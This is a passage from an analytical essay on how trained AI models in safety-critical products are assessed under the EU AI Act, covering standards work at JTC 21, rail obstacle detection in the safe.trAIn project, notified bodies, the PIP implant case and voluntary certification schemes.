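This is a sensible way to concentrate effort, and the usage levels are fairly easy to apply. The classes are less helpful, because the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on whether the available methods are sufficient. For a camera-based detector, the maker and the assessor will disagree about this. A maker who considers test data and a runtime monitor sufficient will choose Class II, while an assessor who thinks the data could never be complete enough will choose Class III. TR 5469 contains no test to decide between them.

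As a technical report, TR 5469 also contains no requirements; the TS 22440 series is supposed to supply them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for the same three situations, for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the series covers all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning, and also covers how security threats can affect safety.

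The whole series was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft open for comment until 11 April 2026. Even after publication, an international technical specification will not give a presumption of conformity, because only a European standard cited in the Official Journal can do that.

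### A regional train without a driver

Rail has a stricter procedure than most sectors for judging new technology, and it has agreed numerical targets. CENELEC published EN 50716 in 2023 to replace EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on board trains. The new standard accommodates iterative development better, but it does not specify what evidence would make a trained model acceptable at a given safety integrity level.

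From 2022 to 2024, a German research consortium led by Siemens examined what such evidence could look like. The project, safe.trAIn, concerned a driverless regional train on ordinary lines, where people, animals and cars can get onto the track. A trained model has to detect them from far away. At 100 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.8 m/s² needs about 480 metres to stop. At that distance, an adult is only about 14 pixels tall in the image from a camera with 2,000 rows of pixels and a vertical field of view of 30 degrees.

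EU law requires anyone who proposes a significant change to the railway to follow the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, set out in Regulation (EU) No 402/2013. The proposer, usually a manufacturer or a rail company, must identify the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable. The method allows three ways of showing this, and all three are hard to apply to a trained obstacle detector.

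The proposer can follow a recognised code of practice. EN 50716 is the obvious one for software. It works for the conventional programs around the model, but not for the model's training.

The proposer can also compare the train with a similar system that has already proved safe in use. Driverless metros have run for decades, but mostly on tracks that the public cannot easily reach, so they are not similar enough. A human driver would be a more natural comparison, but it is doubtful whether a person counts as a reference system under the regulation. The proposer would also first have to measure how far away drivers notice someone on the track.

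Finally, the proposer can estimate the risk explicitly. For electronic systems, EU law provides design targets, and another member state may not demand stricter ones before it recognises the result. If a function's failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths, it may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours. This less strict target equals the Commission's indicative figure for driverless road vehicles, so demonstrating it would take as many failure-free hours.

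Testing alone was never meant to prove that a system meets these targets. For systematic faults, which include the errors of a trained model, the law requires safety and quality processes that match the target and come from commonly acknowledged standards. No such standard exists yet for training a model, so the third way runs into the same problem as the first. Rail has an agreed numerical target, which road transport lacks, but no agreed way to show that a camera meets it.

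The safe.trAIn researchers tried to fill this gap with a safety argument. Siemens engineers listed known weaknesses of trained models, which they call AI safety concerns. For example, the training data may not represent the railway line, or small disturbances may change the model's output. For each concern, they derive verifiable requirements, gather the evidence and connect it to the safety case for the train. The team also designed a development process that repeats the relevant checks whenever engineers retrain the model.

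For the first concern, a verifiable requirement might be that the model detects a person at 480 metres in 3,000 independent approaches, in each kind of light, without a miss. That is as precise as the lift-door clause. But people rarely stand on the track while a test train approaches, so the team would have to stage or simulate nearly all of these approaches and show that the simulations are realistic.

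Showing that the whole train is safe is harder than addressing individual concerns. Addressing every weakness on a list makes the train safe only if the list is complete, and it does not produce a failure rate that can be compared with one in ten million hours. The method is still clearly better than a general statement that the developers followed good practice, because a critic can name a missing concern and the team has to respond.

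That critic should be the independent assessment body, which the common safety method requires for every significant change. It checks whether the proposer applied the method correctly and whether the results are sound, and writes a safety assessment report. The proposer remains responsible and may disagree with parts of the report, provided it justifies and records its reasons. With a trained model, an assessor who finds a gap has only her own judgement to set against that of the engineers who built it, because she cannot cite a clause of EN 50716 as she could with conventional software.

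### Where the AI Act's standards stand

CEN and CENELEC gave the work on the AI Act to a joint technical committee, JTC 21. In July 2026 it had 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, but most of the published ones do not support the Act's requirements. The dates in the table come from catalogue entries, including CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, and from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

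| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began 7 May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began 7 May 2026, publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias and datasets | In development in July 2026 |

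EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's first standard for the Act, is a quality management standard. It supports Article 17, which deals with how a company organises its work. The requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy, robustness and data quality, are in other articles, and no cited standard covers them yet. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) therefore seems to overstate the standard's effect in saying that it "changes everything".

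This affects products under Section A of the Act's Annex I. Toy makers, for example, can assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Under the Act's amended Article 43(3), a maker whose product contains high-risk AI keeps such an option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or common specifications, for all the Act's requirements on the system. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. If neither is ready by August 2028, makers will not be able to use the option.

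### Why the work ran late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, well before lawmakers adopted the Act, and originally wanted them by the end of April 2025. JTC 21 therefore started work on standards for a law whose text was still changing. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives two further reasons: the committee is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and the Commission was asking for standards "where there is no existing state of the art".

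Part of the delay was deliberate. Researchers at the JRC, the Commission's in-house science service, note that the request explicitly required measures to involve small companies and societal groups, and that building consensus from the ground up takes time. Using international standards could have saved some of that time, but many were written to help organisations manage their own risks, whereas the Act protects people from risks posed by the product.

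The lack of a state of the art is the more serious reason, because more meetings would not have fixed it. Committees are good at choosing between methods that work. EASA's machine learning research project could not find a method for measuring whether a dataset is complete, and a standards committee was unlikely to do better.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies also decided to skip the formal vote where the enquiry went well, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The planned dates for the cybersecurity and risk management standards are already later than that. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If the risk management standard takes as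 long, makers will have about 13 months to apply it before the Act's requirements take effect for their products.

### Assessing AI, and serving two laws at once

JTC 21 had published a technical report earlier, in December 2024, on how assessors would use its standards (TR 17894). The opening pages, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describe a review of current assessment methods and an analysis of their gaps, across industry in general and in individual sectors.

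The report identifies vocabulary as one gap. Different documents define the same terms differently, and assessors find it hard to turn the definitions into something they can check. If one laboratory counts a "failure" whenever a detector misses a person in a single image, and another counts one only when the doors close on someone, their failure rates cannot be compared.

The report also identifies ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI. However, an assessor needs product requirements to certify a product, and the first cited standard contains requirements for the company. The report's discussion of how the Act would combine with machinery law is also out of date, because it was written before lawmakers moved machinery to Section B.

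In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 40(2) of the AI Act to address the split between AI standards and sector standards. The Commission must now ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help makers comply with the AI Act and the laws in its Annex I together. Where appropriate, these should be harmonised standards. A single standard for AI in lifts could then cover both the AI Act's accuracy requirement and the Lifts Directive's requirement that doors not crush anyone.

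This approach is right because only a standard for a particular product can sensibly contain a figure like 99.9%. But the duty has no deadline, and lawmakers want the joint standards to build on harmonised standards cited under the AI Act, almost none of which exist yet. For rail and other Section B products, there will also be little to combine until the Commission writes AI requirements into each sector's own rules. In the meantime, machine makers can use the AI Act's standards once they are available.

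The usual pace of standardisation makes this worse. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission proposed in October to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Even at the faster pace, a joint standard requested in January 2027 would arrive in 2031. The Commission also wants to clarify when it may use common specifications. These could be quicker, but the Commission would have to answer the same technical questions with fewer engineers involved.

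### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Standards committees consist largely of people whose employers pay for their time, which favours big companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received a complaint about the Commission's handling of the process. It raised concerns about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in the committee. On 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

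Standards committees need people from industry, because a standard for lift doors written without lift engineers would be dangerous. Their presence is a greater concern for AI because the committee must either decide how much risk is acceptable or leave that decision to makers, and companies have an obvious interest in the latter. There is no public evidence that companies pushed the risk management draft in this direction, and its lack of limits has an innocent explanation, but outsiders can't tell whether companies did so because they can't see who argued for what.

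The accelerated procedure has added to these worries. The law firm CMS reports that critics think a smaller drafting group threatens consensus, and that some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. CEN and CENELEC answer that the measures are temporary and that the public enquiry remains. Outsiders can object to a text during the enquiry, but they have less influence than the people who write the first version.

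Price is another barrier. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German edition of the draft from €173.40. At that price, the 35 documents that JTC 21 had in development in July would cost about €6,000, which is trivial for Siemens but not for a patients' group or a company with five employees. In a March 2024 ruling on toy standards, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. It is hard to defend charging people to read the standards that determine whether their lifts count as safe.

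### Evidence that others can check

In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, every maker would have to devise its own proof of compliance, and every assessor would have to work out what that proof means.

Bisconti and Galisai also defend the absence of thresholds, because a general AI standard has to cover both content moderation and medical diagnosis, and no single miss rate could suit both. They want general standards to fix the methods and the structure of the evidence, and sector standards to add the figures. Hospitals and railways could then use the same robustness test with different pass marks. The aviation draft ED-324 and the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 are steps towards such sector standards,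 although ISO/PAS 8800, too, leaves the figures to the maker.

The argument is convincing for general standards, but it does not justify the lack of a second layer. Until that layer exists, a maker can obtain a presumption of conformity for its procedures when nobody has agreed how well its product must work. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that the division could lead the AI authority and the sector authority to each assume the other has checked something.

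Their best practical proposal is that a standard could require the measured properties to stay stable when conditions vary within set limits, rather than require identical outputs. Two laboratories that test the same model may get slightly different results, for example because their computers round numbers differently. Laboratories would report how much their results varied, and makers would supply a test environment in which others could repeat the measurements.

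Rules like these would help even without a pass mark. Suppose one lift company reports that its camera misses the obstruction in 1% of images, and another that its camera misses 1% of obstructed closings. The first camera takes 90 images during a three-second closing, so if its misses are scattered at random, it will almost never miss a hand for the whole closing. The second lets the doors close on someone in 1 of every 100 obstructed closings. Today both companies could write "99% accurate" in their files. If a standard required them to count closings, state the number of tests and describe the light, buyers could see which camera is better, and after a few years the lift committee would have the data to set a limit.

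## Who assesses, and what voluntary certificates show

Even if a standard required lift companies to count the door closings in which a camera missed a hand, someone would have to check that they had counted honestly and correctly. An outside assessor's judgement is more reliable than the company's only if the assessor is independent, so that it loses nothing by refusing a certificate, and competent enough to recognise a bad product.

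The value of a certificate depends on how many unsafe products the assessor refuses. Suppose one in five detectors that makers submit is unsafe. If an assessor refuses 90% of the unsafe detectors and 5% of the safe ones, about 2.6% of the certified detectors are unsafe. If it refuses only 30% of the unsafe ones and none of the safe ones, about 15% are unsafe, but the buyer sees the same certificate. An assessor could refuse too few unsafe detectors because it fears losing a client or because it knows too little about machine learning.

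### What an assessor would have to check

The maker of a lung-scan detector reports that the detector found 450 of 500 tumours. To check the data behind this figure, an assessor could have its own radiologists relabel a random sample of the scans. If they agreed with the maker's labels on all 300 scans in a sample, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels were wrong. The assessor would also have to look for patients whose scans are in both the training set and the test set, which it couldn't do from a description of the data alone.

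Training records are harder to check. An assessor could retrain the model from the recorded data, code and settings and see whether it performs equally well, but this may cost too much for a large model. The assessor can more cheaply check at least that hospitals get the model the maker tested, by calculating a short digital fingerprint from the tested model's weights file and comparing it with the fingerprint of the file in devices on sale. If even one weight has changed, the fingerprints will differ.

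The most informative check is to repeat the test on scans the maker has never seen. Suppose the assessor has 100 confirmed tumours and objects if the detector finds 83 or fewer. A detector that really finds 90% would fail about 2% of the time, and one that finds only 75% would fail about 98% of the time. A detector that finds 87% would usually pass, so a test this small can catch large exaggerations but would usually miss slight ones.

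Assessors mostly read what the maker has written. Notified bodies review only a sample of the files for most class IIb medical devices, and RDW relied on Tesla for much of its driving data. Notified bodies may also know little about how products perform after sale. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a trade group has asked European authorities to give notified bodies access to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database.

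From August 2028, assessors of high-risk AI in Section A products will have stronger rights. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body may examine the training and test data where relevant, and may ask the maker for further evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the maker's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It gets access to the trained model's parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. Putting tests before access to parameters is mostly sensible, because a test on new scans requires a working copy of the detector, and reading its weights would reveal little. But an assessor satisfied with the maker's tests need not run its own, and a well-written test report may hide a problem that new data would expose.

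### What quality audits missed at PIP

An assessor can audit the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking products, rather than concentrate on the product itself. This approach can fail badly, as it did with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

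The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP hid the industrial silicone from the auditors. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case (C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, but left it to national law whether they owe damages. German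 courts rejected Schmitt's claim, but French appeal courts found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards other women.

The rules are now stricter, as the Medical Devices Regulation requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, during which the notified body tests samples of the product. An equivalent check for software would be to compare fingerprints of the model's weights, which would take minutes.

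An audit of a quality system can miss an honest mistake as well as a fraud like PIP's. An auditor may confirm that a company reviews its labels, keeps its test set separate and signs off every version, even though its detector misses tumours in a group of patients nobody thought to include. An inspector walking through the company's offices will not find that mistake, whereas the French inspectors who visited PIP did find the silicone.

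Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German accreditation body DAkkS, worry about the opposite omission, where a product is examined but the maker's quality system is not audited. Their paper, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, maps the assessment procedures in the product laws and finds that several involve no such audit, including some that combine a design examination with the maker's own production control. They consider a one-off examination of a continuously learning or black-box model inconclusive, because its behaviour may change or surprise people, and much then depends on how the company responds.

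This argument is convincing for models that learn in use, although notified bodies normally refuse to certify medical devices of that kind. It is too strong for a frozen model, because a test on enough representative scans shows much about how that version performs, however opaque it is. The company's procedures matter afterwards, when hospitals change scanners or the maker retrains the model.

Jacobs and colleagues also criticised the Commission's first proposal for amending the AI Act, which would have made the quality audit compulsory but removed the rules on examining the AI system itself. Under some procedures, an assessor could then have certified the company without testing the product. The version the European Union adopted in July 2026 avoids this by requiring an audit of the quality system and keeping the rules on technical documentation and tests. After what happened at PIP, that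 was the right decision. The adopted version does not apply to machinery, however, where the maker can still choose an assessment centred on its quality system.

### Who may assess AI

The AI Act has its own rules for designating notified bodies, but since its adoption in 2024 it has also let bodies designated under other product laws assess AI on certain conditions. The July 2026 amendment clarified this route and added a deadline. A body that already assesses lifts or medical devices may check the AI in those products if its national authority, as part of that existing designation, has examined it against four paragraphs of Article 31. Two of the paragraphs require independence, so the body must have no stake in the maker or its competitors, and its staff may not help design the systems they assess or sell advice about them. The other two require competence, including permanent access to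 enough people who know the relevant types of AI and data.

Existing bodies must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each application lists codes that define what the body may assess. Eleven codes cover the product laws in Section A, three cover types of biometric system (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition) and eight cover AI technologies. To assess the lung-scan detector, a body would need the codes for medical devices and for AI that processes images and video.

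The technology codes are a good idea, because an engineer who can judge a lift's brakes may know nothing about overfitting. But they are coarse, with the same image code covering a CT scan and a video of a lift door, so the product code has to account for the difference. Another code covers "other emerging AI technologies", including AI agents, and it is hard to see how an authority could check competence in technologies not yet listed. Machinery has had no code since it moved to Section B, so a body that checks a robot's person-detecting camera does not need an AI Act designation.

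The amendment's binding article sets January 2028 only as the deadline for existing bodies to apply, so a body that has applied can probably continue assessing AI while it waits. But the preamble describes these bodies' power to assess AI as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. Taken literally, that would end it in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk requirements start to apply to their clients' products. The Commission should confirm well before the deadline that bodies that have applied can continue.

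No public count of the bodies designated under the AI Act is readily available. Designation started late because each country first had to appoint an authority to do it. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their AI Act authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate assessors of AI medical devices. Lawmakers cited the slow creation of national assessment frameworks as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

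Experience under medical device law suggests how long designation can take. Notified bodies could apply under the Medical Devices Regulation from November 2017, and the first was designated in January 2019, about 14 months later. A body that applied under the AI Act on the last possible day and waited 14 months would be designated in March 2029, nearly eight months after the requirements take effect. The 2026 amendment should shorten the wait. Bodies can reuse documents from their existing designations and need to apply only once, even if they work under several product laws. Where sector law provides for it, a single procedure can cover designation under both that law and the AI Act.

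Nobody knows yet how long makers will wait for an AI Act assessment, since products do not need one before August 2028. The wait will probably depend mainly on staffing, because AI developers also want to hire the people who can relabel data, rerun training and design a fair test.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices are exempt from assessment by a notified body, whatever their risk class. AI in these devices is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, even if a wrong answer could kill the patient.

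### Certificates for a process, a system or an organisation

Companies that do not need a notified body, or do not want to wait for one, can use voluntary schemes. Three well-known schemes cover quite different things.

| Scheme | What it covers | How the check works | What a buyer of the lung-scan detector still would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNE certificate | A company's processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI functions | LNE audits the company | Whether this detector finds enough tumours |
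| Fraunhofer AI assessment catalogue | One AI system | An assessor answers structured questions from documents and measurements | Whether the system meets the legal requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body audits the management system | How well any particular system works |

According to Hussain and colleagues, LNE, the French metrology laboratory, requires a company evaluating a model to justify its measures of success, report performance separately for relevant subgroups, and test with failed sensors and under attack. Results of repeated tests must agree within limits the company set at the design stage. The company must also test in real conditions and tell customers about the remaining risks. If the risk analysis calls for it, one team must develop the model and another must evaluate it.

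A company that does all this is much more likely to notice a bad detector. But LNE sets no requirements for the AI function itself, because the scheme is meant for every sector. If a company specifies that its detector should find 70% of tumours, and carefully shows that it does, LNE can certify its process.

Hussain and colleagues, one of whom works at LNE, also rank ways of checking a claim by how much confidence they give. Self-declaration gives none, although it makes a company think about its weaknesses. Reviewing documents gives relatively little, since a company can write procedures and then ignore them. An audit, in which the assessor interviews staff and looks at internal tools, gives medium to high confidence, depending on its length and the auditors' skill. Tests by the assessor give the most. LNE's own scheme uses audits, which rank second. The ranking is reasonable for claims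 about a product, but an audit can show whether a company will monitor its detector next year, which a test cannot do.

The catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, comes closer to assessing the product itself. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The catalogue predates the final AI Act and is not a harmonised standard, so a good result gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

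ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, has the least to do with the product itself. A certificate shows that an organisation has assigned responsibilities for AI, assesses the risks of AI and tries to improve. The auditor may not be able to judge a model. Jacobs and colleagues note that meeting the accreditation standard for bodies that audit management systems does not by itself show that a body is competent to assess technical systems. A hospital should therefore treat such a certificate as information about the supplier and still ask for test results for the detector.

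Few of these schemes have much of a track record. Hussain and colleagues surveyed nine AI certification schemes, and only three had launched: LNE's, one in Malta and one in China.

### A team that certified its own system

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) report a full trial of the Fraunhofer catalogue in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The system they assessed recognises emotions in faces for an art installation, a film whose plot changes with the viewer's expression. The original software was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt its network, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

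The rebuilt network sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team's tests also showed that the network gave its chosen answer an average probability of only 27%, barely more than an equal split between the four. This problem would not appear in documents that report only accuracy. The data included no information on age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could check whether the network worked equally well across these groups.

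The team added images, labelled them by demographic group and trained a larger network. Accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%, and the team concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The catalogue helped because it led the team to look for problems, which they then fixed. They also published the code, so others can repeat the work.

An outside assessor might have been harder to satisfy. The pass mark for accuracy was 60%, so a system that misreads nearly one face in three counted as reliable. The network is right 68% of the time, so its average confidence should be about 68%. The team treated the rise in confidence to 79% as an improvement, but if that is the average over all predictions, the network's confidence was too low before and is now too high.

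The fairness result is also debatable. The network was right for nearly 70% of white faces and 62% of African-American ones, a gap the team considered acceptable, but for only 46% of people aged 70 or over. The team could not find more images of old people and noted that they were not the installation's main audience. This accuracy may be good enough for an art installation, and the team says other uses would require a solution first. But the developers decided which gaps were acceptable, and they assessed only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, partly for lack of time. Another trained model also supplied some of the demographic labels, and its mistakes could distort the comparison.

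Autischer and colleagues state that they evaluated their own system and that the result does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. A company under pressure to sell might leave out these limits and say only that its system is certified.

### Public money for testing

Outside assessors need data, equipment and methods, and governments have paid for some of each. Since 2023 the EU and national governments have funded testing and experimentation facilities for AI in health, manufacturing, farming and cities, with more than €220 million planned over five years. TEF-Health's *AI Act compliance for health AI* offers to help developers test, validate and document medical AI against the Act's requirements.

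This gives small companies access to tests they could not afford alone. But the developer is the customer, and a test that helps a developer improve its model does not replace an independent test.

The facilities could do more for assessors by holding test sets that makers cannot see. If each of the 51 notified bodies for medical devices collected its own 100 scans of confirmed tumours, they would need 5,100 in total. A health facility could instead collect 2,000, give each body a random selection for each assessment, and replace scans as makers learn about them. The bodies would then apply similar tests, and a maker could not gain much by choosing the body with the easiest images.

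France has funded research on methods through Confiance.ai, which ran from 2021 to 2024 with a budget of about €45 million. The programme brought together companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales with research institutes. It produced a development method and a catalogue of software tools, some tried on industrial tasks such as inspecting welds. The method and tools mainly help makers produce better evidence. Assessors can use the same tools, but they still have to decide what result is good enough.

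Hussain and colleagues wrote their report for PRISSMA, a research project on autonomous mobility that ran from April 2021 to April 2024. They conclude that until standards show makers how to comply, people may have to stay in the loop and vehicles should keep fallback systems that do not depend on AI. These measures limit what the trained model can do by itself, a safeguard engineers already relied on before the project.

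### When the client pays the assessor

A maker chooses its notified body and pays the fees. If one body is strict, the maker can take its next product to another, whose certificate is equally valid throughout the EU. Critics therefore argue that assessors compete on leniency.

Some evidence supports this. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* offered notified bodies the file for an invented hip implant that resembled a recalled one, and found a Slovak body prepared to approve it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely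 report that a factory complied. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much payment alone matters.

The European Union adopted part of this remedy in July 2026, though not for the products discussed here. For certain systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, the developer applies to the Commission, which appoints a notified body and can dismiss it at once for poor work. The developer still pays the body directly but does not choose it, which removes much of the body's incentive to be lenient. Lawmakers could extend this arrangement to medical devices and lifts without spending public money on assessments.

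Assessors also have a commercial interest in strict requirements. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV assessment companies, has warned that fewer independent checks under the planned medical device reform could create new risks for patients. The association's members sell those checks, although its warning may still be justified.

The main answer to the charge that assessors are lenient is accreditation. Jacobs and colleagues explain that each member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors the assessors. It does not compete for clients, so it has no commercial reason to be lenient. Accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence. But examining an assessor's staff and procedures does not show whether it would refuse a bad product, a limit also seen in the PIP case.

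An accreditation body could test the competence of notified bodies by sending each one the same detector with a planted fault, such as test scans copied from the training set, and recording which ones notice. Accredited laboratories already take part in similar comparisons, in which several of them measure the same sample. For trained models this would be fairly cheap, because copying software costs almost nothing, and it would measure competence more directly than reviewing CVs.

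Market surveillance provides a second check, because authorities can examine a product after sale even if it is certified. French inspectors, not the notified body, exposed PIP, but only after years of sales and after ruptured implants had alerted them. Missed tumours are rarely so obvious, so authorities that wait for complaints will learn little about medical AI. To learn more, they would have to buy or borrow approved detectors and test them on their own scans. They could use the same sealed test sets as the notified bodies.
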